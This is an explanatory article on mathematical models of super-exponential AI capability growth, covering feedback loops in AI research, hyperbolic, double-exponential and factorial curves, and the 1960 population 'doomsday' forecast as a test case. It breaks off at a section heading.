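# Super-exponential growth models of AI capability and the assumptions they require

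## What super-exponential growth is and why it is applied to AI

In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, so the growing quantity eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Forecasters use it to model the possibility that AI systems will do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, and that the better systems will do that research faster. They use factorial, double-exponential and hyperbolic curves, among others, and each requires its own assumptions about how much progress research produces and how quickly its results are used in further research.

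### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth differ in how the percentage growth rate changes over time. A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount in every period, so its percentage growth rate falls. An exponential quantity grows by the same percentage every period, and a super-exponential quantity grows by an ever larger percentage. The quantities in the table all start at 1 and double in their first step. After that, the linear one keeps adding 1, the exponential one keeps doubling, and the super-exponential one multiplies by 3, then 4, then 5, which is factorial growth.

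| Period | Linear | Growth rate | Exponential | Growth rate | Factorial | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 4 | 100% | 6 | 200% |
| 4 | 4 | 33% | 8 | 100% | 24 | 300% |
| 5 | 5 | 25% | 16 | 100% | 120 | 400% |
| 6 | 6 | 20% | 32 | 100% | 720 | 500% |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, requires the growth rate of a super-exponential to eventually exceed, and stay above, any constant level. A rate that climbs from 50% a year towards 100% and settles there does not qualify, because a steady exponential of 110% a year would still overtake it. Equivalently, the doubling time must shrink towards zero, whereas for an exponential it stays constant.

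Some super-exponential curves also reach infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. The factorial column, at one step per period, stays finite at every date.

### The feedback loop in AI research

AI research is unusual in that its product can do the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this workforce then produces better AI systems. Older technologies had feedback too, since better computer chips run better chip-design tools. They suggest that AI may differ because, as it replaces people on more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the process. The loop is already partly in place. By August 2026, they report, AI was completing 26% of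 research and development work at the AI company Anthropic with only high-level human supervision.

Chan and colleagues focus on software because a better AI system can contribute to further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration produced by software alone, with the stock of computing hardware fixed.

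Modeling the loop requires a measure of improvement. The usual choice is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is how much a given amount of computing achieves relative to a starting date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. Its simple benchmark is the compute needed to train a system to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold, growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

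Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by A. If A rises tenfold, a data centre with the same chips can do what ten such data centres did before. Research effort, written L, is the total human and AI labour that goes into improving algorithms. Once AI does research, effective compute supplies part of that labour, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures effective compute in researcher-equivalents.

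In each round of the loop, research effort raises A, higher A raises effective compute, and more effective compute supplies more research effort for the next round. How much of a gain is passed on at each step depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another while everything else stays the same. If 1% more research effort speeds up progress by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Elasticities along a chain multiply. If 1% more efficiency raises AI capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of research by 0.5%, then 1% more efficiency raises the pace of research by only 0.25%.

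*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes how fast AI is improving from whether its progress is self-amplifying. In the simplest version of the model, more money, computing power or human researchers speed up progress without changing whether gains amplify from one round to the next. A self-improvement loop may also start to amplify its own gains before anyone can see the acceleration in the data.

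### Good's argument and its missing quantities

The idea of such a runaway loop predates any machine able to do the research. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would devise.

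Good's argument depends on repetition. As Ord describes it, the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. This implies an endless series of improvements but does not establish that they lead to an explosion, because Good did not say how much each improvement helps the next.

Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% better, that successor designs one that is 25% better, the next gain is 12.5%, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none reaches 2.4 times the first machine's capability. If the gain stays at 50%, growth is exponential from round to round. It is super-exponential only if the percentage gain keeps rising without limit.

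Good also left out how long each improvement takes. If each round yields a 50% gain but takes twice as long as the previous one, capability grows more slowly than linearly over time.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the first missing quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show that the speed of growth depends on both the size of a return and its delay. In that reactor each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was slow because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach the same multiplication factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of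 a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky chose the reactor as a simpler process to start with and did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

In 2013 nobody had either number for AI, and Yudkowsky laid out informal arguments that pointed in opposite directions. Most interesting problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, which suggests that reinvested gains would soon dwindle (an "intelligence fizzle"). Human evolution suggests otherwise, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each step up in intelligence was apparently not ten times harder than the last. Yudkowsky called this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". Both arguments are analogies from outside AI research, and neither gives a usable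 figure.

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the premise missing from Good's argument. His "proportionality thesis", quoted in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis addresses the size of the gains from each round of improvement but not how long each round takes. Someone who rejects it can accept all of Good's premises without accepting that an intelligence explosion follows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the improvement loop.

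### Competing meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the debate uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which people define very differently. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, count the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. By that definition, it has been going on for years. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the strictest definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), where the term means a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They add, "We are not there yet."

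A single writer may use more than one of these meanings. According to Cunningham's survey of definitions, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories rises at a compounding rate. Ord deliberately uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off.

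Under these definitions, full autonomy and runaway growth can each occur without the other. Progress could slow even with an AI system doing all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the system's capability. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some share of the research tasks, but an explosion can still occur if that share shrinks fast enough and efficiency rises fast enough.

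"Intelligence explosion" also varies in meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. "Explosive growth" often refers to growth above a threshold, such as the 30% a year for world output that the researcher Tom Davidson adopted in 2021, which a plain exponential can meet.

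Cunningham and colleagues stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and instead ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Other claims about AI improving itself should be as specific, because they could refer to any feedback at all, self-sustaining acceleration, super-exponential growth, singular growth or full autonomy, which are different conditions.

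### Curves that go to infinity

Sandberg (2009) argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that a singular growth model, which reaches infinity in finite time, may still fit present and near-future growth accurately. No physical quantity becomes infinite, but a highly simplified model need not hold for all time and may later leave the range in which it applies. Sandberg is responding to growth theorists who hold that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible and who accept only equations that avoid it. Sandberg also collected the meanings that writers had given to the word "singularity", and found few people, if any, who thought literally infinite progress plausible.

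Ord notes that an exponential often describes the start of a process very well, until some limiting factor that was too small to notice bends the curve into an S. A hyperbola, the most common singular curve, can describe the early part of a bounded process in the same way. It may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability, because so much of its rise comes near the end. A modeller who uses a hyperbola claims that it fits better over this range than equally simple alternatives, such as an exponential.

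Human population growth shows both the use and the limits of such a model. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 study Ord summarises, found that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. A population that grows this way follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The actual population departed from this curve in the 1970s. Although the equation had fit the data for so long, it could not have been used to predict when it would stop fitting.

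The date at which a model reaches infinity is at most a deadline before which some factor outside the model must stop growth from following the curve, not a forecast of an event on that date. This makes the models easier to defend but less informative, because a short acceleration that stops just above today's level and one that continues through many orders of magnitude may begin on the same curve.

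### What the models turn on

A modeller first has to settle the return on research. Chan and colleagues note that in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a constant rate of progress has required more and more research labour. The AI loop generates extra labour as it runs, so acceleration depends on whether that labour grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

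Each round of improvement also has to wait for training, which can take three months or more for a frontier system. However good the idea behind a new system, it cannot help with research until it is trained. An equation in which improvement feeds back continuously leaves out this wait.

Data, computing power for experiments, and human labour for tasks that only people can do may stay scarce while AI labour becomes plentiful. If AI finished nine tenths of a project instantly and people had to do the last tenth at their old speed, the project would take a tenth of the original time, and further improvements in the AI's nine tenths would not shorten it.

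What A should measure is also unsettled. Most recent models track efficiency, and Ord observes that a runaway rise in efficiency is really a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but they need not be more intelligent than the first. Tadepalli doubts that more researchers can always make up for less ability. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

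Even when researchers agree on what to measure, the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better, and overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

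## When a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time

Most mathematical models of the AI feedback loop come down to one equation, in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. For algorithmic efficiency A, the equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the amount A gains per unit of time, k is a positive constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly the current level of A affects further progress. Each doubling of A makes progress 2^p times as fast. In models of AI research, p depends on how much extra research effort speeds up progress and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The value of p determines the shape of the curve.

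### Power-law growth

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises without limit if p is above 1.

When p equals 1, the solution is the exponential A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. For any other p, collecting the A terms on one side and integrating gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

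If p is below 1, the right side rises at a constant rate forever, and A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−p)). This growth is linear for p = 0, quadratic for p = 1/2 and proportional to the tenth power of time for p = 0.9. Every growing exponential eventually overtakes these curves.

If p is above 1, the right side falls at a steady pace and reaches zero on a definite date. The left side is then 1/A^(p−1), which can be zero only if A is infinite. Setting the right side to zero gives the date, t* = 1/((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)). Because kA₀^(p−1) is the growth rate at the start, g, this simplifies to

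t* = 1/((p − 1)g)

and the whole curve is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(p−1))

This curve is a hyperbola. It climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line at t*, called a vertical asymptote, and passes every finite level before that date.

The formula needs g as a continuously compounded rate. A factor of 2.5 a year, the recent pace of algorithmic efficiency on the GPT-2 benchmark, corresponds to g = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. People have done most of the work behind that pace, so it does not measure the loop. But suppose, for illustration, that a self-sustaining loop started at the same speed:

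| p | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting level | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.9 years | never |
| 1 | 7.5 years | never |
| 1.01 | 7.3 years | 109 years |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years | 10.9 years |
| 1.5 | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Near p = 1, the date of infinity is extremely sensitive to p. Changing p from 1.01 to 1.1 moves the date by almost a century. The time to the first thousandfold rise is much less sensitive. It is 7.5 years on the exponential and 7.3 years on the hyperbola with p = 1.01, so the two curves would be hard to tell apart in data, although only the hyperbola reaches infinity in finite time. At p = 2, nearly all the growth comes at the end. A reaches 10 times its starting level after 90% of the time to infinity and 1,000 times after 99.9%.

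*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses the p = 2 case to calculate when AI capability would become infinite. In this model, human engineers of fixed intelligence improve AI exponentially until it matches them. AI then takes over the engineering, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA². Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes human intelligence starts at 100 times the machine level. On these assumptions, AI matches the engineers after about 10 years and reaches infinity 2.2 years later, an interval equal to 1/g for that doubling time.

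Kendiukhov offered these numbers as an illustration, because the ratio of human to machine intelligence is very hard to measure. A tenfold error in that ratio moves the date by only about five years. An error in the exponent matters more. If p were 1.1 after the handover, with the same growth rate at that moment, the last stage would take 22 years instead of 2.2.

The equation does not have to hold exactly for the date t* to be useful. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) treat the power law as a lower bound. If A always grows at a rate of at least kA^p, with p above 1, then it reaches infinity no later than t*. This result requires the bound to hold at every level of A, including levels that nobody has observed.

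### A test for any growth law

Economists use the power law because it is simple and covers both slow and explosive growth, but AI research may not follow it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord therefore studies the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that is positive at and above the starting level, and derives two separate conditions.

For growth to be super-exponential, the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, must rise without limit.

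Reaching infinity in finite time requires more. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite (the integral converges), A reaches infinity at that date. If the total grows without bound (the integral diverges), A eventually passes every level but is finite at every date. Ordinary sums show the same distinction, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 2, whereas 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually exceeds any given number.

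For the power law, the integral converges exactly when p is above 1, and its value is then the t* found earlier. A power law therefore meets both conditions or neither, so any super-exponential growth in a power-law model reaches infinity in finite time. Other functions can meet the first condition but not the second.

### Double-exponential growth

The simplest such function is f(A) = kA·log A, with log meaning the natural logarithm and A starting above 1. Its growth rate, k·log A, rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. To find the curve, let B = log A. The growth rate of A is the speed at which B rises, so dB/dt = kB, and B grows exponentially. A is then an exponential of an exponential:

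A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

A quantity that grows this way squares itself in every fixed interval of time. Starting from 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10^16, at equal intervals. It never reaches infinity in finite time, because that would take infinitely many of these intervals. The integral also shows this, since the time needed to reach level A grows as log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without limit.

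If the logarithm is squared, so that f(A) = kA·(log A)², the same substitution instead gives dB/dt = kB², the power law with p = 2. B follows a hyperbola, and both B and A reach infinity at t* = 1/(k·log A₀). Starting from 10, A also passes through 100, 10,000, 100 million and 10^16, but each squaring takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many squarings fit in before t*.

The table gives the long-run shape of A for a range of growth laws, leaving out constants.

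| f(A) | A(t) | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | √t | slower than linear |
| constant | t | linear |
| √A | t² | quadratic |
| A | e^t | exponential |
| A·log A | e^(e^t) | super-exponential, always finite |
| A·(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | singular |
| A^1.1 | 1/(t* − t)^10 | singular, hyperbolic |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | singular, hyperbolic |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | singular, hyperbolic |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | singular |

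As the last rows show, a curve can reach infinity in finite time without being a hyperbola. Close to t*, the curve from A·(log A)² is higher than any hyperbola with the same asymptote, and less of its rise happens just before t*. The curve from e^A is below every such hyperbola, with more of its rise in the last moments.

If growth follows a power of A, the gap between exponential and singular growth looks tiny, because any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because a randomly chosen exponent p would almost never be exactly 1. Ord objects that this reasoning assumes a power law. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because they benefit weakly from one another's work, then growth follows A·log A, which falls in the gap. Ord still considers the gap narrow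 in equations of this kind, because duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. The gap is much wider when each round of improvement takes a finite time, and it also includes factorial growth at a fixed pace.

Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence that growth will reach infinity in finite time. Ord's example is a capability, A, that grows by about 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising in equal steps, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but finite at every date.

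The convergence test also removes part of the difficulty of choosing a scale for capability. Switching from A to log A turns a double exponential into a plain exponential, but it does not remove an infinity, because log A goes to infinity on the same date as A. Some other changes of scale do remove it. For example, if A is the average time a system works before making a mistake, an infinite A corresponds to a success rate of 100%, which is a high standard but not an impossible one. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the equations first contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

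### Why measured returns cannot settle the question

Forecasters often test for explosive growth by measuring an elasticity, here the percentage by which progress speeds up when A rises by 1%. Under a power law, this elasticity equals p at every level of A, so one good measurement above 1 would establish that A reaches infinity in finite time. Jafari and colleagues propose such a test, in which AI companies and regulators would estimate the elasticity from the slope of logged data and treat the runaway hypothesis as falsifiable.

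Ord reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Whether the integral converges depends on f all the way up, and slow growth over one range can be offset by faster growth over another. Returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the modeller assumes a form for f. Three simple functions show how badly a measurement can mislead:

- **f(A) = A·log A.** The elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. It is above 1 at every level, and A never reaches infinity.
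- **f(A) = √A + A²/1,000,000.** Around A = 100 the elasticity is 0.5, which suggests strongly diminishing returns. Above about 10,000 the second term dominates, and A reaches infinity in finite time.
- **f(A) = A²·(1 − A/1,000,000).** At A = 1,000 the elasticity is almost exactly 2, as on a steep hyperbola. A levels off at one million.

Someone who correctly measured 1.14 in the A·log A case but wrongly assumed a power law would calculate a date for an infinity that never occurs. Kendiukhov similarly argues that current exponential trends fit any assumed link between an engineer's intelligence and the pace of progress, because the modeller can always adjust k to match.

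The measured elasticity also depends on where zero is on the capability scale. If A grows exponentially, its elasticity is 1. Adding 10 points to every score doesn't change the systems or their progress, but it raises the measured elasticity to 2 at an original score of 10. Jafari and colleagues treat scales that differ by an added constant as equivalent and choose one by convention. Whether A reaches infinity in finite time doesn't depend on that choice, but the elasticity does, so the result of their test can too.

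An elasticity above 1 still shows that the percentage growth rate rose with A over the measured range, and it supports a forecast of further acceleration just beyond that range. Ord would count it as limited evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 as limited evidence against one, but would also ask how the elasticity has been changing. Near 1, even this limited evidence is hard to use, because measurements of AI capability are rough and tiny differences in f determine whether an explosion occurs.

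### The population forecast for November 2026

World population followed a hyperbola for long enough to test the method. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They used 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their model, as Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, summarises it, was a power law in which the growth rate itself rises with population. The fitted curve was

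N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. In the notation used for AI, p was about 2.01, so the growth rate was almost proportional to the number of people alive. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%.

The predicted date, 13 November 2026, had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error also depended on the assumed curve. A later refit, *End of the world in 2026?*, found that a curve reaching infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fit the data reasonably well, though it judged the fit by eye.

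Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. Von Foerster and his two co-authors thought people were different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against hunger, disease and other hazards, so its growth rate can rise with its size. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, connects this argument to von Foerster's work in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. In this account, people's ability to organise themselves removed the old checks on population and so made hyperbolic growth possible.

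The forecast stayed accurate for longer than other researchers expected. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that it would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to the *Science* news report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). For 1960 the formula gives 2.8 billion people, and the actual figure was roughly 3 billion. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms found that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993.

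The growth rate had peaked 30 years before that, in 1963, at just over 2% a year, and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula implied a rate of about 1.6% in 1963, so the real population was growing faster than the formula predicted when its growth rate peaked. This hid the slowdown in the population totals for decades. A modeller who tracked the growth rate would have seen the hyperbola fail much sooner than one who tracked the total population.

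After that the gap widened quickly. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* records that the United Nations announced a population of 8 billion on 15 November 2022. The formula gave 45 billion for that date. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), using UN projections, puts the population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, growing 0.83% a year. The UN expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*.

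Demographers pointed out in the 1960s that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right, but the formula would not have reached that limit until 2025, with some 120 billion people alive, because each doubling takes about half the time left before the formula reaches infinity. The acceleration ended because, as Cohen told Gibbs, people chose to have fewer children. Fertility has continued to fall, and IISD reports 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. We can therefore know that growth must stop without knowing which limit will stop it or how soon.

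How far the 1960 paper failed depends on its purpose. The economist Javier Birchenall, in a *Science* comment quoted by Slashdot, calls it a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. On that reading, the infinity showed that the growth law had to change. MacEachern finds the authors' intent harder to determine, because von Foerster defended the paper against critics as if he were serious.

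### Kremer's model of population and technology

Kremer's 1993 study of population growth also supplied an economic mechanism for the hyperbolic pattern. A simple version needs two assumptions. People produce ideas, so the growth rate of technology T is proportional to the number of people:

(dT/dt)/T = cN

Output above subsistence leads to more people, so population rises until output per person is back at subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, output is T·N^a, where a is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is then T/N^(1−a), and holding it constant means that each 1% rise in technology raises population by 1/(1 − a) percent. Combining the two assumptions gives

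dN/dt = (c/(1 − a))·N²

This is the power law with p = 2, very close to the exponent that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had fitted. Neither assumption alone would produce an infinity. With a fixed population, technology would grow exponentially, and with fixed technology, population would level off. Kendiukhov singles out this feature of Kremer's work, that growth becomes explosive only when each factor increases the other. Models of AI research have the same structure, with AI labour in place of population.

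The model failed because higher output no longer led to proportionally more people after 1963, although people went on producing ideas. Population data up to 1958 could not have revealed this, because the link had held until then and the data recorded only the combined effect of the whole feedback loop. To foresee the change, a demographer would have needed separate evidence about how families behave as they become richer.

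The wide range of the data did little to make extrapolation reliable either. Over the period that von Foerster and colleagues fitted, their curve rises almost thirtyfold with an exponent close to 2 throughout. The pattern broke down before the population had tripled again. Extrapolated backwards, the same formula puts the first human some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The fit is still good evidence that population growth accelerated with population size for two thousand years, and that an exponential would have described those years badly.

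## Factorial growth and the conditions that would produce it

A quantity grows factorially when round n multiplies it by n:

A(n) = n·A(n − 1), with A(1) = 1

After n rounds, the result is n factorial (n!), the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In the AI feedback loop, the tenth system would be ten times as efficient as the ninth. No substantial model of AI progress appears to use this curve. The recent models that Ord reviews in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* are power laws, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives hyperbolic growth as its example of what recursive self-improvement could produce.

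The factorial is still worth working out because it is about the simplest curve that is super-exponential but finite at every date. It also follows from the modest-sounding rule that the percentage gain rises by the same number of percentage points each round.

| Round n | Doubling, 2^n | Factorial, n! | Factorial divided by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.6 million | 3,500 |
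| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 trillion | 40 million |

Doubling is ahead at first, by 8 to 6 in round 3. The factorial overtakes it in round 4, and from then on the ratio of the factorial to the doubling grows by a larger factor every round.

### Between exponential and double-exponential growth

Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for large factorials, shows how fast the curve rises:

log(n!) ≈ n·log n − n + ½·log(2πn)

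For n = 10, Stirling's approximation gives 3.60 million, against the exact 3.63 million. As n grows, the n·log n term dominates log A, whereas under exponential growth log A grows like n. The two differ by the factor log n, which is 2.3 at round 10, 4.6 at round 100 and 6.9 at round 1,000.

In factorial growth, round n multiplies capability by n, so the percentage gain per round rises in equal steps (100%, 200%, 300%). A differential equation instead uses the continuously compounded growth rate, which is the logarithm of the multiplier, or log n per round. If all rounds take equally long, this rate rises without limit but only logarithmically. It takes 90 more rounds to double from its value at round 10.

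To compare the factorial with the growth laws in continuous time, we need the growth rate in terms of A instead of n. Taking the logarithm of n·log n gives log(log A) ≈ log n + log(log n), and for large n the second term is small beside the first. The growth rate is then roughly log(log A), so

f(A) ≈ A·log(log A)

The approximation is crude in early rounds. At round 10, log(log A) is 2.7, while the actual rate over the next round is 2.4. But it correctly places the factorial between the exponential, where f(A) = A, and the double exponential, where f(A) = A·log A. The double exponential does not reach infinity in finite time, so the slower-growing factorial doesn't either. The double exponential still grows much faster than the factorial. A quantity that starts at 2 in round 1 and squares itself every round is at about 10^154 in round 10, when the factorial has reached 3.6 million.

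### Growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%

Ord's example of a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is a factorial in disguise. In month k the capability is multiplied by 1 + 0.1k, which equals (10 + k)/10. Multiplying the first n of these together gives

A(n) = (10 + n)! / (10!·10^n)

This is the factorial curve from round 11 onward, with each multiplier divided by ten. The table compares it with steady growth of 10% a month and with Ord's approximation, e^(0.05t²), where t is in months.

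| Months | Steady 10% | Rising by 10 points a month | e^(0.05t²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 310 | 1,340 |
| 24 | 9.8 | 81 million | 3.2 trillion |

Ord's approximation gives 1,340 after a year instead of 310 because it treats the growth as continuous. The growth rate at time t is 0.1t, and the area under that line, 0.05t², is the total rise in log A. A rate of 120% that compounds continuously multiplies A by e^1.2, or 3.3, over a month, whereas a gain of 120% added once at the end of the month multiplies it by only 2.2. Compounding all twelve monthly rates continuously would raise the total from 310 to about 2,440. However, the rate in Ord's approximation climbs from zero and reaches 10% only at the end of the first month, which lowers the total to 1,340.

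The right figure depends on whether a gain feeds into further research immediately or only at the end of the month. The gap between the two widens over time, because log A grows as t² on the smooth curve but only as n·log n on the monthly one. In continuous form, Ord's curve obeys dA/dt = A·√(0.2·log A), so it grows faster than factorially but slower than double-exponentially.

Three months of such data would be easy to misread. Steady growth of 20% a month raises A by almost the same factor (1.73 against 1.72), so someone who tracked only the level would miss the acceleration. Someone who noticed it and fitted a power law would overestimate it. The growth rate has nearly tripled while A has risen by only about 70%, and a hyperbola steep enough to match would reach infinity roughly a month later, when A on the factorial curve is 2.4 times its starting level.

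### What research would have to deliver

In the usual model of AI research, the exponent λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, and the exponent β measures how strongly progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of hardware, effort grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The difference λ − β is the net effect of extra effort and harder ideas, and it equals p − 1 in the power law dA/dt = kA^p.

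How large must this surplus be for growth to be factorial? The calculation that follows is an illustration with every constant set to 1, and its numbers are not estimates from any published model. Suppose that rounds are equally long and that effort changes only between rounds. Each round then raises log A by A^(λ − β). On a factorial curve, the step from round n to round n + 1 must raise log A by log(n + 1). Putting A = n! and equating the two gives

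(n!)^(λ − β) = log(n + 1)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

λ − β = log(log(n + 1)) / log(n!)

The numerator of this fraction hardly changes, while the denominator grows like n·log n, so the required surplus falls from 0.058 at round 10 to 0.026 at round 20 and 0.004 at round 100. It has to keep falling towards zero without ever reaching it.

Starting all three paths from the same level at round 10 shows what happens if the surplus does anything else.

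| Round | Surplus needed for factorial growth | A if the surplus is zero | A on the factorial curve | A if the surplus stays at 0.058 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
| 15 | 0.037 | 540 million | 1.3 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 20 | 0.026 | 80 billion | 2.4 × 10^18 | 10^249 |

With no surplus, A grows exponentially, multiplying by e (about 2.7) in every round. With a surplus fixed at 0.058, A would have more than 100 trillion digits in round 21. The solution to the corresponding differential equation, with p = 1.058, reaches infinity at a finite time. A stays finite here only because the rounds have a fixed length.

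The exact figures depend on the constants, but any constant that multiplies the gains cancels out of the ratio between neighbouring rounds. By that measure the surplus is even smaller, about 0.015 at round 10 and 0.005 at round 20. Measurements of AI capability are too rough to distinguish a surplus of 0.015 from zero.

Nothing in the equation would make the surplus fall along this path, so factorial growth is unlikely if each gain depends only on how capable the current systems are. It is more natural if the gain depends on how many rounds have passed. Suppose engineers discover one new component each round, and every existing design yields one workable successor for each component known so far. In round n there are n components, so the number of designs multiplies by n. This growth is exactly factorial because the number of components rises at a steady pace, regardless of how many designs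 exist.

### Combinations of existing ideas

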